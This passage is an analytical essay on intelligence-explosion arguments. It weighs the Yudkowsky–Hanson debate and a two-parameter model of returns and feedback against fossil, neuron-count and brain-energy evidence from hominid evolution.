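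### Units of ability and the proportionality thesis

The value of a depends on how ability is measured. If ability rises as the square of brain volume, a linear trend in volume is a curved trend in ability, and a is twice the value estimated from volume. The same change of scale halves b, so ab stays the same. This makes ab a sounder basis for prediction than either parameter alone, but "a machine with b = 1" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a scale for ability.

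Ord gives an example from chess. Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, are logarithms of a more basic quantity that gives the odds of one player beating another. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, and both descriptions are correct. Taking logarithms can turn an exponential into a straight line, but it can't remove a true singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

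Scale matters for Chalmers's proportionality thesis too, because the equal increases in designer and design could be absolute amounts or percentages. If they are absolute amounts, a process with no feedback can satisfy the thesis. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0, and each designer works for one unit of time on a copy of itself. A designer of ability 1 produces a successor of ability 2, and a designer of ability 1.1 produces one of ability 2.1. The extra 0.1 carries over in full, but each generation still gains only one unit over the last.

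If the increases are percentages, the thesis is much stronger. With a = 1 and b = 1, a designer that is 10% better produces a successor that is 10% better, and growth is exponential. The successor is only 7.5% better with a = 1/2 and b = 1, and 15.5% better with a = 1 and b = 2. In this model, the percentage version of the thesis holds exactly when ab is 1, so accepting it means assuming the borderline case between growth that slows and growth that runs away.

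Even equal absolute steps could produce an explosion if each one took less time. Ord describes an early version of this idea by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI. If researchers running on computers take two years to double computing speed, the faster researchers take one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after, and the total never exceeds four years. The argument requires the length of a generation to fall towards zero, a condition that is not part of the proportionality thesis.

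### "Flatline or blow up"

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post of 1 December 2008 in his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky compared feedback to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. He described adding feedback as replacing y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y). In the model above, this means changing b from 0 to 1, where y is cumulative effort.

The post then makes a bolder claim. It says that steady natural selection improved brains at a constant or slightly rising rate, and that brains that stayed the same then produced exponential or faster growth in technology. If the end of this chain fed back into its beginning, Yudkowsky argued, progress "should either flatline or blow up". Anything in between would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns". His examples of flatlining were the optimising compiler and Eurisko, which made the few improvements available to them and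 then stopped.

Half of the claim follows from his premises. If hominid evolution had no feedback and its progress was linear or accelerating, a is at least 1, and a machine with b = 1 grows exponentially or faster. But feedback in the past would undermine those premises. If a is 1/2, a machine with b = 1 keeps improving at a constant rate instead of flatlining or blowing up, and it would do much the same if a were 0.45 or 0.55.

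Only exactly exponential growth requires an exact value of ab, and over a limited range it is hard to distinguish from growth at nearby values. With a = 1 and b = 0.9, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before, and a thousandfold gain takes about 14 times as long as the first doubling. The same gain takes 10 times as long with b = 1 and about 7.5 times as long with b = 1.1. Ord makes the more general point that returns measured over a finite period can't settle whether growth will eventually explode, because a slow stretch may come before a fast one or after it.

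The model produces a flatline only if something is added to it, such as a ceiling on ability or a threshold below which a mind can't improve itself. Yudkowsky's 2013 version of the claim, "bottleneck or breakthrough", uses a threshold. In it, a self-improving mind either gets stuck without outside help or breaks through into rapid growth, and the few minds on the border drift towards rapid growth. A threshold does separate minds that stall from minds that keep improving, but whether the latter explode still depends on ab.

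Yudkowsky also wrote in the debate that an AI would miss "the human timescale keyhole", meaning that its progress would look either negligible or overwhelming to people. This claim about speed is easier to defend. The values of a and b don't determine how long the first doubling takes. It could take anywhere from seconds to centuries, depending on whether the machine can rewrite its software or must wait for new factories, and people could comfortably follow only a small part of that range. But this argument depends on how fast computers and factories work, and hominid evolution provides no evidence about that.

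Hanson objected to treating a range of models as a range of probabilities. He imagined a company telling investors that a small investment is bound to be worthwhile because, in nearly all models of demand for its product, demand either barely grows or soars. Investors would rightly answer that very few companies ever see such growth. Hanson added that few species or nations ever grow a thousandfold. Yudkowsky replied that some companies do succeed on that scale, so no universal law of diminishing returns prevents it. That is true, but it shows only that explosive growth is possible.

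Phil Goetz, a reader of the December post, questioned the intuition that a loop must either die out or explode. He wrote that it is convincing only if nothing in the process counteracts growth, which seemed unlikely to him. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. He offered bureaucracy, which expands in good times and slows economic growth. But he argued that an AI would have no such institutions inside it, and he asked why it wouldn't remove any similar obstacle it met.

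The model supports Goetz on the mathematics. Resistance that grows with ability acts as a reduction in b, and it does not have to be finely tuned. With a = 1, reducing b from 1 to 3/4 turns exponential growth into growth as the fourth power of time, and reducing it to 1/2 gives quadratic growth. Yudkowsky's answer works for obstacles that a clever machine could remove, such as bad incentives, but less well for resistance that comes with ability itself. Goetz suggested one source of such resistance in the same discussion: systems tend to grow to the limit of the complexity they can manage, so a more capable system may have as much difficulty improving itself as a simpler one did. In hominids, the longer childhoods that larger brains required were another source, though their effect was small.

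In *Hard Takeoff*, posted the following day, Yudkowsky conceded that no mathematics could numerically predict the course of an explosion. A reader asked how he could then call a gentle course unlikely. He answered that one can estimate the size of a target without predicting the path of what might hit it, as astronomers do when they calculate how narrow a region an asteroid must pass through to strike Earth later. The answer is sound in principle, but astronomers have a good idea of how an asteroid's possible paths are distributed, and nobody has a comparable distribution for a and b.

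### Whether anyone can observe design effort

Fossils preserve brain size and age, but not the amount of selection that produced those brains. Yudkowsky has an imaginary critic raise this objection. The critic prefers to extrapolate computer speeds from transistor counts, because transistors can be counted, whereas "difficulty" and "knowledge" are invented quantities, and other invented quantities might give quite different forecasts.

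Hanson had made a similar argument in "Test Near, Apply Far", published on 3 December 2008. He said that abstractions are easy to invent, so people should show that a new one is useful on familiar cases with plenty of data before applying it to distant ones. A theory of how Einstein had his insights, for example, should also explain ordinary people's everyday insights. He preferred to rely on concepts from fields such as growth economics, where hundreds of researchers had spent decades testing them.

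Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have worked before humans existed, and which concepts already tested on other animals would have predicted a species that builds cities. Hanson admitted that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction. The example shows that the rule can fail when something new arrives, but it doesn't help us choose which untested concepts to trust instead.

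Yudkowsky gave a better reply the next day. He observed that more than one abstraction usually fits the past, and used Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as an example. Computing power might be a function of time, of the growing sums that companies invest in factories and research, or of the work of engineers who think at a certain speed. All three fit the same history, but they give different forecasts once the engineers themselves run on faster chips. So Hanson's preferred trends also involve a choice of abstraction, even if a less visible one.

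But the reply applies equally to hominids, where constant returns without feedback and diminishing returns with feedback fit the same line. Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether any research showed that selection on brain size had avoided diminishing returns, and said that a fourfold difference between human and chimpanzee brains was far from enough to establish it. Yudkowsky knew of none, but argued that the genes involved in human brains did not seem to have needed a thousand times as much selection as those involved in chimpanzee brains. That rules out extremely poor returns, but a could still be well below 1.

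The objection that E is unobservable is weaker for evolution than for most kinds of design. The rate equation from population genetics shows what would have to be measured, and researchers can control or estimate most of it in a laboratory. Growth economists already use equivalents of a and b and can at least count researchers. The distinction between returns and feedback therefore passes Hanson's test reasonably well, but any confident value of a for hominid brains fails it, because nobody has measured how selection on them changed.

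### Growth modes, accelerating returns and the Lucas critique

Hanson instead left out design effort and looked at growth rates. In a 2008 post quoted by Yudkowsky, he listed four growth modes, long periods of steady exponential growth that each began with a sudden speed-up: animal brains from about 600 million years ago, humans from about 2 million, farming from about 10,000 and industry from about 200. He estimated that in the human mode the population grew from around ten thousand to around four million by the start of farming, doubling about every 225,000 years. This was about 150 times as fast as the earlier growth in animal brains. He expected another such transition.

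Hanson's modes can't replace a and b, because the animal mode tracks brain size, the human mode tracks population and the later ones track economic output. A larger human population is not the same as a more capable human brain. His comparison does show that growth can speed up abruptly without anyone redesigning a brain, so not every acceleration needs that explanation.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasts based on computing trends, also extrapolated from growth over time, but he thought evolution itself involved feedback. In his account, the more capable products of each stage help create the next, so progress accelerates from the first cells through brains to technology. Ord notes that Kurzweil favoured an equation in which the rate of progress is proportional to A log A, where A is the level already reached. Its solution is a double exponential, which outgrows every ordinary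 exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. Kurzweil thought the long-run data already showed such growth.

The implications of an accelerating trend depend on whether evolution contained feedback. Suppose ability grew exponentially. Without feedback, the returns to design effort must have been exponential, with I = e^E, and a machine's ability would become infinite in finite time for any positive b. If the growth instead came from feedback with a = 1 and b = 1, a machine with b = 1 would continue the exponential. Reading evolution as a feedback process therefore gives less reason to expect a break with the past. For hominids, though, Kurzweil's account requires a loop that raised the strength of selection or the supply of mutations, and an accelerating trend does not show that such a loop existed.

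Kurzweil had a chart that showed Moore's Law continuing smoothly past the point where a $1,000 computer matched a billion human brains. Yudkowsky asked him in person why the trend would keep the same pace once minds like that were designing the chips. Kurzweil suggested that better chips might become harder to design at the same rate as the designers improved. Yudkowsky, who allows that this was an off-the-cuff answer, saw no reason for the two rates to match. He didn't expect a series of ever-shorter doublings like Solomonoff's, but he did think that faster engineers would make faster progress.

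His general argument borrows from the economist Robert Lucas. In the decades after the Second World War, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which looked like a trade-off governments could exploit. The relationship had held while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted higher inflation to bring unemployment down, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded in 1976 that a pattern observed under one policy may not survive a change of policy. To predict the effects of the change, economists need to know the preferences and constraints that led people to produce the pattern.

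In the two-parameter model, the exponent of the time curve, a/(1 − ab), depends on both the difficulty of the problem and the feedback available to the designer, so it changes whenever b does. With a fixed at 1, changing b from 0 to 1 turns the curve from a straight line into an exponential. Yudkowsky imagines engineers who think a million times as fast as people and get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. It would be strange if they took as long as human engineers to produce the next generation of chips, even allowing for the time needed to build and test them.

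The Lucas critique is therefore a sound objection to extending Hanson's or Kurzweil's curves unchanged to a new kind of designer. But we can't tell from it which way the new curve will bend, or by how much, unless we know a and the change in b. Hanson could fairly say that replacing a well-measured trend with two poorly measured parameters may make a forecast worse. Yudkowsky accepts that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and he predicts only a direction. He is less cautious about a, which he treats as a fact about how hard minds are to improve. By Lucas's standard, that is true only if a different designer would face the same returns as natural selection did.

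## What the timing of hominid evolution can test

If natural selection supplied design effort at a roughly steady rate, dated fossils can constrain estimates of how steeply the returns to that effort fell. A steep fall would appear as a slowdown, with each gain in ability taking much longer than the one before. Yudkowsky tested for such a slowdown by comparing two intervals, and researchers have since used hundreds of fossils to measure how fast brain size increased.

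### The interval test

Suppose that the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* added the same amount of ability. If the second step required ten times as much effort as the first, and effort accumulated at a constant rate, the second step should have taken ten times as long. Yudkowsky gives 3.2 million years for the first step and 1.8 million for the second. Under these assumptions, the second would have taken 32 million years, and *Homo sapiens* would not appear for about another 30 million years.

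Less extreme curves give predictions closer to the real dates. The table uses the two-parameter model without feedback, so ability is total effort raised to the power a. It sets the ability of *Australopithecus* at 1 and adds 1 at each step, which matches brain volumes of 450, 900 and 1,350 cubic centimetres. If a is 1/2, abilities of 1, 2 and 3 require total efforts of 1, 4 and 9. The two steps therefore require 3 and 5 units of effort, so the second takes 1.67 times as long as the first. The last column starts from 2.2 million years, the length of the first interval on current fossil dates.

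| Returns to design effort | Cost of second step relative to first | Second interval if the first took 3.2 million years | Second interval if the first took 2.2 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing (a = 2) | 0.77 | 2.5 million | 1.7 million |
| Constant (a = 1) | 1 | 3.2 million | 2.2 million |
| Square root (a = 1/2) | 1.67 | 5.3 million | 3.7 million |
| Cube root (a = 1/3) | 2.71 | 8.7 million | 6.0 million |
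| Each step costs ten times the last | 10 | 32 million | 22 million |
| *Actual interval* | | *1.8 million* | *1.7 million* |

Taken literally, both sets of dates favour increasing returns. But the comparison is too crude to distinguish neighbouring rows, because a modest error in the size of the steps or the steadiness of the effort would shift the answer by a row. It is more informative about the bottom row, which is off by a factor of more than ten.

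### Whether the steps were equal

Yudkowsky raises the objection that the two steps may not have been equal in size. For the dates to be consistent with a tenfold fall in returns, the first step would have to be about 18 times the size of the second using his dates, or 13 times using current ones. These ratios exceed ten because the first step also took longer.

He answers, with what he admits is hand-waving, that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes all seem to change at a constant or moderately increasing rate. Brain volume allows a rough check. Early *Homo erectus* brains varied widely, so the result depends on which figure represents the species. If that figure is 900 cubic centimetres, volume grew by about 205 cubic centimetres per million years before *Homo erectus* and 265 afterwards. If it is 750 cubic centimetres, the rates are 136 and 353. In percentage terms, growth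 slowed by a quarter in the first case and sped up by half in the second. None of these calculations gives a slowdown close to tenfold.

Any measure of the steps is still open to dispute, because nobody knows how ability depended on the features that fossils and tools preserve. *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominid from Indonesia, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024). *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (2026) describes another small-brained species whose frontal cortex had nonetheless departed from the ancestral form. Stone tools don't settle the dispute either, because different measures of them give different trends, according to *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026). The length of cutting edge that toolmakers got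 from a given weight of stone rose sharply until the Middle Palaeolithic and then levelled off, which suggests falling returns. But the number of steps in making a tool stayed almost flat until about 600,000 years ago and then rose, which suggests rising returns.

### The pace of brain growth

Brain volume remains the best-dated series. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined fourteen earlier studies into a sample of 233 specimens spanning 3.19 million years. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their brain volumes gives growth of about 52% per million years. At that rate, brain volume takes 1.7 million years to grow from 450 to 900 cubic centimetres and just under a million to grow from 900 to 1,350. But fitting a straight line assumes a constant percentage rate, so it can't reveal a slowdown.

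Gingerich therefore also sorted the fossils into periods of 100,000 years, about the precision of their dates. In this grouping, brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. Nearly all the growth took place in about 1.2 million of those 3.2 million years.

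These phases depend partly on the method. Grouping the record into 200,000-year periods makes the two flat phases look like random change, and without any grouping most of the record looks flat. Even so, steady effort and a smooth returns curve probably wouldn't produce long pauses. During a pause, selection may have stopped favouring larger brains, or useful improvements may have been temporarily hard to find. The dates can't distinguish these explanations, but a permanent, steep fall in returns fits poorly with growth that resumed after 800,000 years.

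The interval test also assumes that brains improved within populations. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge argued that hominid species hardly changed while they existed, and that the trend toward larger brains arose because larger-brained species did better than smaller-brained ones. If so, the number of years between two species would be a poor measure of how much selection went into improving the brain.

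Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, using 285 cranial capacities and 431 body-mass estimates. Many dates and species labels were uncertain, and 184 of the skulls had no matching body-mass estimate. They therefore generated 1,000 versions of the dataset, drawing the uncertain values from plausible ranges, and paired them with 1,000 possible family trees. They then separated changes over time within each species from differences between species.

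Brain size relative to body size increased within species, and the number of branching events in a lineage's history did not predict relative brain size. Brain size also increased faster in later species. The increase was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. The correlation between a species' place in time and its rate of increase was 0.74. The main findings held in 24 versions of the analysis, including some that changed how species were classified or how missing body masses were filled in.

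Other studies also find that growth sped up. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) compared four models of relative brain size in hominids. The best-fitting model combined a trend towards larger brains with acceleration, although acceleration alone fitted almost as well. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (Dunbar, 2026) finds that australopithecine brains were about as large as expected from the pattern in other primates, and that relative brain size rose steeply from about 2.5 million years ago. Without the two earliest species, the increase is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

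Researchers still disagree about how gradual the growth was. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) emphasises frequent periods of little change and casts doubt on whether processes within species explain the trend. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite an earlier study by Andrew Du and colleagues that attributes 64% to 88% of the increase to change within lineages. They add that a weak but persistent pressure would look like noise over short spans and a trend over long ones, so frequent pauses are compatible with long-term directional change.

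### Whether selection drove the growth

A July 2026 reanalysis casts doubt on whether there was steady selection for larger brains. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, measured the shapes of 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls and compared six models of how they had evolved. In the line leading to *Homo sapiens*, the braincase changed mainly by becoming relatively taller and broader. A random walk with no preferred direction had 96% of the statistical support for this change, and steady directional selection had about 4%. For overall braincase size, a model of fluctuation around a stable average had 84% of the support, and directional selection had 0.1%.

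If nothing had consistently favoured better brains, the interval test would have no design effort to measure, but the study can't establish that nothing did. It divides the *Homo sapiens* line into only six groups, which leaves little information for detecting a trend, and it starts with early *Homo*, so it omits most of the first interval. Removing early *Homo* from the Neanderthal line changed which models fitted best. A random walk in this kind of model can also have steps of any size, so it could describe strong selection that kept changing direction as well as pure chance.

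Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, asked how much brains could have grown by chance alone. They assumed an effective population of 5,000 and about 74,000 generations, and used an estimate of the heritable variation in brain size. The growth in Gingerich's data was 3.4 standard deviations beyond what they would expect from chance. A second calculation, which allowed for new mutations, put it at 2.1. So selection probably contributed, but the average strength it needed over long spans was too weak for ordinary field studies to detect. Selection may not have acted on brain size directly. In a model by González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, brains grow as a by-product of selection on another trait.

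Comparisons with living apes add evidence of selection but don't show when it happened. *Accelerated evolution increased craniofacial divergence between humans and great apes* (Gómez-Robles, Drennan and colleagues, 2025) found that the human skull changed shape about twice as much as it would have if all apes had evolved at the same rate. That figure is an average over the whole period since the human and chimpanzee lines separated, so it can't show whether progress became harder.

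If brain size is even a rough guide to ability and selection was roughly steady, these findings rule out a tenfold rise in the amount of selection needed for equal steps in ability. They are consistent with increasing or constant returns. Square-root returns fit less well, but they would fit if selection had increased moderately.

### If selection came to focus on brains

Yudkowsky thinks that selection on hominid brains almost certainly became more intense, since competition between humans is more likely to depend on brains than competition between scorpions, which may depend on armour. If so, the returns per unit of effort would be lower than the returns per unit of time. For square-root returns to fit his intervals, effort would have had to accumulate about three times as fast after *Homo erectus* as before. Cube-root returns would need nearly a fivefold increase, and a tenfold rise in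 the effort required for each step would need an eighteenfold one. On current dates, the increases would be about 2.2-fold, 3.5-fold and 13-fold. With the same population and supply of mutations, a threefold increase would mean that the average advantage of a brain improvement rose from, say, 0.5% to 1.5%.

Yudkowsky replies that brain growth seems to have accelerated, so selection could have increased without any fall in returns. On this view, stronger selection mainly removes the need to suppose that returns increased. In absolute terms, brain volume grew between 1.3 and 2.6 times as fast after *Homo erectus* as before, depending on which brain size represents the species. Returns were constant if selection increased by the same factor, but they diminished if it increased by more, in which case the reply fails.

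Yudkowsky also argues against sharply diminishing returns from how mutations spread. If a typical improvement's advantage fell from 3% to 0.3%, its chance of reaching fixation would fall from 6% to 0.6%, and it would take ten times as long to spread. Brain evolution would nearly have stopped. It continued, so he concludes that the returns on individual mutations can't have fallen very far.

This argument sets a minimum for the reproductive advantage of each mutation, but not for the ability it added. Suppose an early mutation added ten units of ability and a later one added only one. Both could have the same advantage if each unit had become ten times as valuable in competition. Yudkowsky accepts that mate choice could inflate the rewards of small differences in this way, but he considers it a strained way to find diminishing returns in the record. He also considers it likely that selection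 came to focus on brains, which would have the same effect to a smaller degree. His argument therefore makes steeply diminishing returns less plausible but doesn't rule out moderate ones.

### Adaptations that must come in sequence

Yudkowsky also considers a much larger shift, in which selection on brains became a thousand times as strong after *Homo erectus*. The last 1.8 million years might then contain as much selection on brains as all of earlier animal evolution. But the human brain looks much like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, not the largely new organ one might expect from such intense selection.

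His explanation is that interdependent parts have to evolve one after another. Stronger selection shortens each stage but can't make dependent stages happen at the same time. At roughly a thousand generations per stage, the 1.7 million years after *Homo erectus* appeared leave time for only about 60 stages. Tripling the advantage of every variant would raise that to about 180, which is still few for building a complicated organ from scratch.

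The similarity of human and chimpanzee brains is therefore weak evidence against a large increase in selection, so we can't use it to defend the assumption of steady effort. The sequence limit also makes brain volume a questionable measure of progress. Many genes each have a small effect on brain size, and selection can act on them in parallel. A new circuit with several interdependent parts would take longer to evolve. Brains could have kept growing at a steady or rising pace while more complicated improvements became harder to make.

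### A bound on returns, but not on feedback

The interval test therefore supports only a conditional bound. From *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*, equal gains in ability did not become ten times as hard to achieve unless selection on brains also became more than ten times as strong, or the early gains were much larger than brain size suggests. The bound covers a threefold range of brain sizes in one lineage. It doesn't show whether returns would have stayed as good beyond human brain size or been similar in other animals. Hominids may well be unusual, since Ben-Dor and Barkai cite a survey of 251 sequences of fossil traits in which directional change was the best explanation for only 5%.

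The timing gives no information about how strong any feedback was. Püschel and colleagues observe that accelerating growth is consistent with theories in which larger brains and social life, culture, technology or language reinforced each other. But a growing outside pressure or increasing returns would fit equally well. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence about why selection changed, and whether larger brains caused the change.

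## What brain size, its cost and the lack of rivals can test

Some evidence about the returns to design effort does not depend on whether selection was steady. If improving cognition had become much harder, that should have affected how large brains had to grow, how much energy was worth devoting to them, and how far one species could get ahead of the rest. The mathematics of selection also sets a minimum on how much each mutation can have contributed.

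### How much tissue better cognition needed

The sceptic claims that each equal gain in thinking takes exponentially more hardware, which in brains means tissue. Brain volume grew from 0.45 litres in *Australopithecus* to about 1.35 litres in *Homo sapiens*. If each of the two steps between them had required ten times as much tissue, it would have reached 45 litres, well over half the volume of a human body. Yudkowsky concludes that human intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware, even after millions of years in which evolution also improved the brain's algorithms, the procedures its circuits carry out.

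The evidence excludes a steep exponential rise in the tissue needed, but not a gentle one. Tissue would also have tripled if each step had multiplied it by about 1.7, and growth by a fixed multiple is exponential. The evidence also can't separate the effects of more tissue from those of better design. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the algorithms. He argues that selection can change an organ's size quickly, so evolution would have produced humans much sooner if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough. If he is right, the growth in tissue measures only part of what the improvement required, and better algorithms could have become very hard to find while brains stayed fairly small.

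Volume might also be a poor measure of hardware. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her laboratory developed a way to count a brain's cells by turning the tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the nuclei in samples of it. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reported that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, and described it as a linearly scaled-up primate brain. The cerebral cortex makes up 82% of the human brain's mass but holds only 19% of its neurons, much as in other mammals.

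Brains do not scale linearly in every group of mammals. According to her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), a primate brain with ten times as many neurons is ten or eleven times as large, while a rodent brain with ten times as many is 35 times as large. If hominids followed the primate rule, a threefold increase in volume meant roughly three times as many neurons. Under the rodent rule, the same increase in neurons would have required a brain about five times as large. Primates had this compact design long before hominids existed, so the amount of tissue hominids needed does not show how much other mammals would have needed.

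The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, puts the plausible range at 61 to 99 billion. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* gives gorillas about 30 billion, so humans have about 2 to 3.3 times as many. This uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion about a hundredfold increase.

Some returns to extra neurons probably diminished. In primates, the number of cortical neurons with long-distance connections rises more slowly than the total. By the formula in Herculano-Houzel's chapter, tripling the neurons in the cortex multiplies those with long-distance connections by about 2.5. That shortfall is mild, and it may not reduce ability at all if ability depends mostly on local connections.

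The total number of neurons in an animal's brain is not enough to gauge its cognitive ability, as elephants show. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, perhaps because a trunk is hard to control. The elephant's cortex is twice the size of ours but has only a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel therefore thinks cognitive ability is limited by the number of neurons in the cortex rather than in the whole brain.

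Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts don't show how the brain's wiring changed. In *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked her about evidence that particular brain systems, including the white matter of the prefrontal cortex, are enlarged in great apes and humans. She saw no conflict with her counts, because a region can grow relative to others while keeping the usual primate ratio of neurons to mass. A scaled-up primate brain could still contain the improved algorithms to which Yudkowsky gives most of the credit.

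Comparisons among living people add little evidence. Brain size correlates with measured IQ at about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or disease could affect both. Yudkowsky gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person with a brain nowhere near twice the size. This suggests that large gains are possible without much more tissue, but it doesn't show how hard they are for evolution to find.

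### Why the brain took more of the body's energy

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the brain's share of resting energy at 3–4% in most mammals, about 8% in monkeys and apes, and 20–25% in adult humans. In a human newborn it is about 87%.

Yudkowsky uses the brain's energy consumption as a second test. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If further thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain and the saved energy would go elsewhere, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough uses efficient bulbs to cut their electricity bill. Hominid brains instead grew and used more energy. He infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists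 call the equivalent effect the Jevons paradox, after Jevons's 1865 observation that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

A simple model shows what this inference requires. Let x be the energy spent on the brain, e the amount of thinking the brain gets from each unit of energy, and c the value of a unit of energy to the rest of the body. If B is the reproductive benefit of thinking, selection favours the x that maximises

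B(ex) − cx.

- If the benefit is logarithmic, the best x is 1/c. Efficiency drops out of the answer, so a better design leaves the brain's energy use unchanged.
- If the benefit grows as the square root of the amount of thinking, the best x is e/(4c²), and doubling efficiency doubles the energy spent on the brain.
- If the benefit levels off at a ceiling, a more efficient design eventually leads to a smaller brain.

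So if better design alone made brains grow, the benefits of thinking must have risen faster than a logarithm, which would count against the sceptic's curve. But in the logarithmic case, x can triple without any improvement in design, either because using the same amount of energy reduces fitness by only a third as much, or because a change in the environment or in competition makes thinking three times as beneficial. The growth of the brain supports Yudkowsky's conclusion only to the extent that neither of these caused it.

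There is a serious case that hominid brains grew because more energy became available for them. The anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 that a richer diet let hominids manage with a smaller gut, which also uses a lot of energy, and that the energy saved went to a larger brain. This is the expensive-tissue hypothesis. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* modifies it by arguing that a brain's energy use depends on its number of neurons rather than its size. Each neuron uses about the same amount of energy across species, so the human brain uses a lot of energy simply because it has so many neurons.

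A gorilla has to eat for about eight hours a day to meet its energy needs. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that this kind of limit restricts the number of neurons in great apes and that human ancestors overcame it. Herculano-Houzel gives cooking the main role in overcoming it, because cooked food is easier to digest and yields more calories.

The timing of cooking only partly fits the growth in brain size. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* dates the first use of fire by *Homo erectus* to about 1.5 million years ago. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, cite evidence that control of fire arose or became established in the Middle Pleistocene, which began less than 800,000 years ago. In Gingerich's grouping of the fossils, brains grew between 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago. Unless cooking began before these dates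 for fire, it can't explain that growth, though more meat might. Cooking could have contributed to the later growth that began about 700,000 years ago.

Easier access to energy also doesn't explain why so much of it went to the brain. Suppose an ape's gut used 15% of its energy and disappeared, and the other organs divided the freed energy in proportion to what they already used. The brain's share would rise from 8% to only 9.4%. Something must have made the brain a better use of spare energy than muscle, immune defence or reproduction. Better algorithms would do this, but so would greater rewards for thinking. Yudkowsky accepts that how much brains grew is very weak evidence about how much a larger brain gains if its algorithms stay the same.

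### Brain growth as a by-product

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that selection can adjust the brain's energy budget until another unit of energy would be equally useful anywhere in the body. A model that González-Forero published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024 casts doubt on this. It simulates females who divide their energy at each age between growing the brain, the rest of the body and ovarian follicles close to ovulation. The brain learns skills that help them get food. Some of the challenges in getting food involve only the individual and the environment, while others involve cooperation or competition.

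In the model, the chance of survival is constant and fertility is proportional to the number of follicles, so selection acts directly only on follicles. Under the conditions chosen for *Homo sapiens*, adult brains still evolve from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, because mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life. Without that genetic link, brain size would not evolve.

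González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain in this model a spandrel, a term the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used for a by-product of selection on something else. The simulated brains are still useful, because they supply the skills that bring in food, which provides the energy to grow follicles. When González-Forero counts these indirect effects, selection favours larger brains at the start of the simulation. The model assumes that brains have no direct effect on survival or fertility.

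Late in the simulation, brains become slightly larger than is best for reproduction, which challenges Yudkowsky's argument. Slightly smaller brains would raise fitness but do not evolve, because the model's genes control how much effort goes into growing each tissue rather than the final size of the brain. If real brains evolved under similar constraints, their energy use would not reliably show how much the last unit of thinking added to fitness.

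But the model gives little support to steeply diminishing returns. To get from australopithecine to human-sized brains, González-Forero had to increase the share of challenges that individuals faced alone and switch from strongly to weakly diminishing returns of learning. With weakly diminishing returns, someone who is already skilled still gets noticeably more food by learning more. Accumulated culture might make this possible, although the model does not simulate culture. The model also cannot show how much ability extra tissue brings, because its assumptions make adult skill proportional to brain mass.

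When González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the simulations with fossils, the simulated path to *Homo sapiens* fitted fairly well. But the simulated Neanderthals reached their full brain size too early, and the brain of the simulated *Homo habilis* swung between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling. They had chosen the mix of challenges to match each species' brain and body size, so the good fit at the end of each path is weak evidence. They describe the by-product explanation as relatively uncertain because it comes from a single model.

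### One species far ahead

Yudkowsky argues that if each improvement in cognition were harder than the last, the leading species would slow down and others would mostly catch up. Chimpanzees, for example, should have had time to evolve a protolanguage while hominids were developing complex grammar from a simpler protolanguage. He compares intelligence with poison. Many species are poisonous, but none has poison so much better than the others' that it has taken over. He therefore takes the existence of only one highly intelligent species as evidence against diminishing returns.

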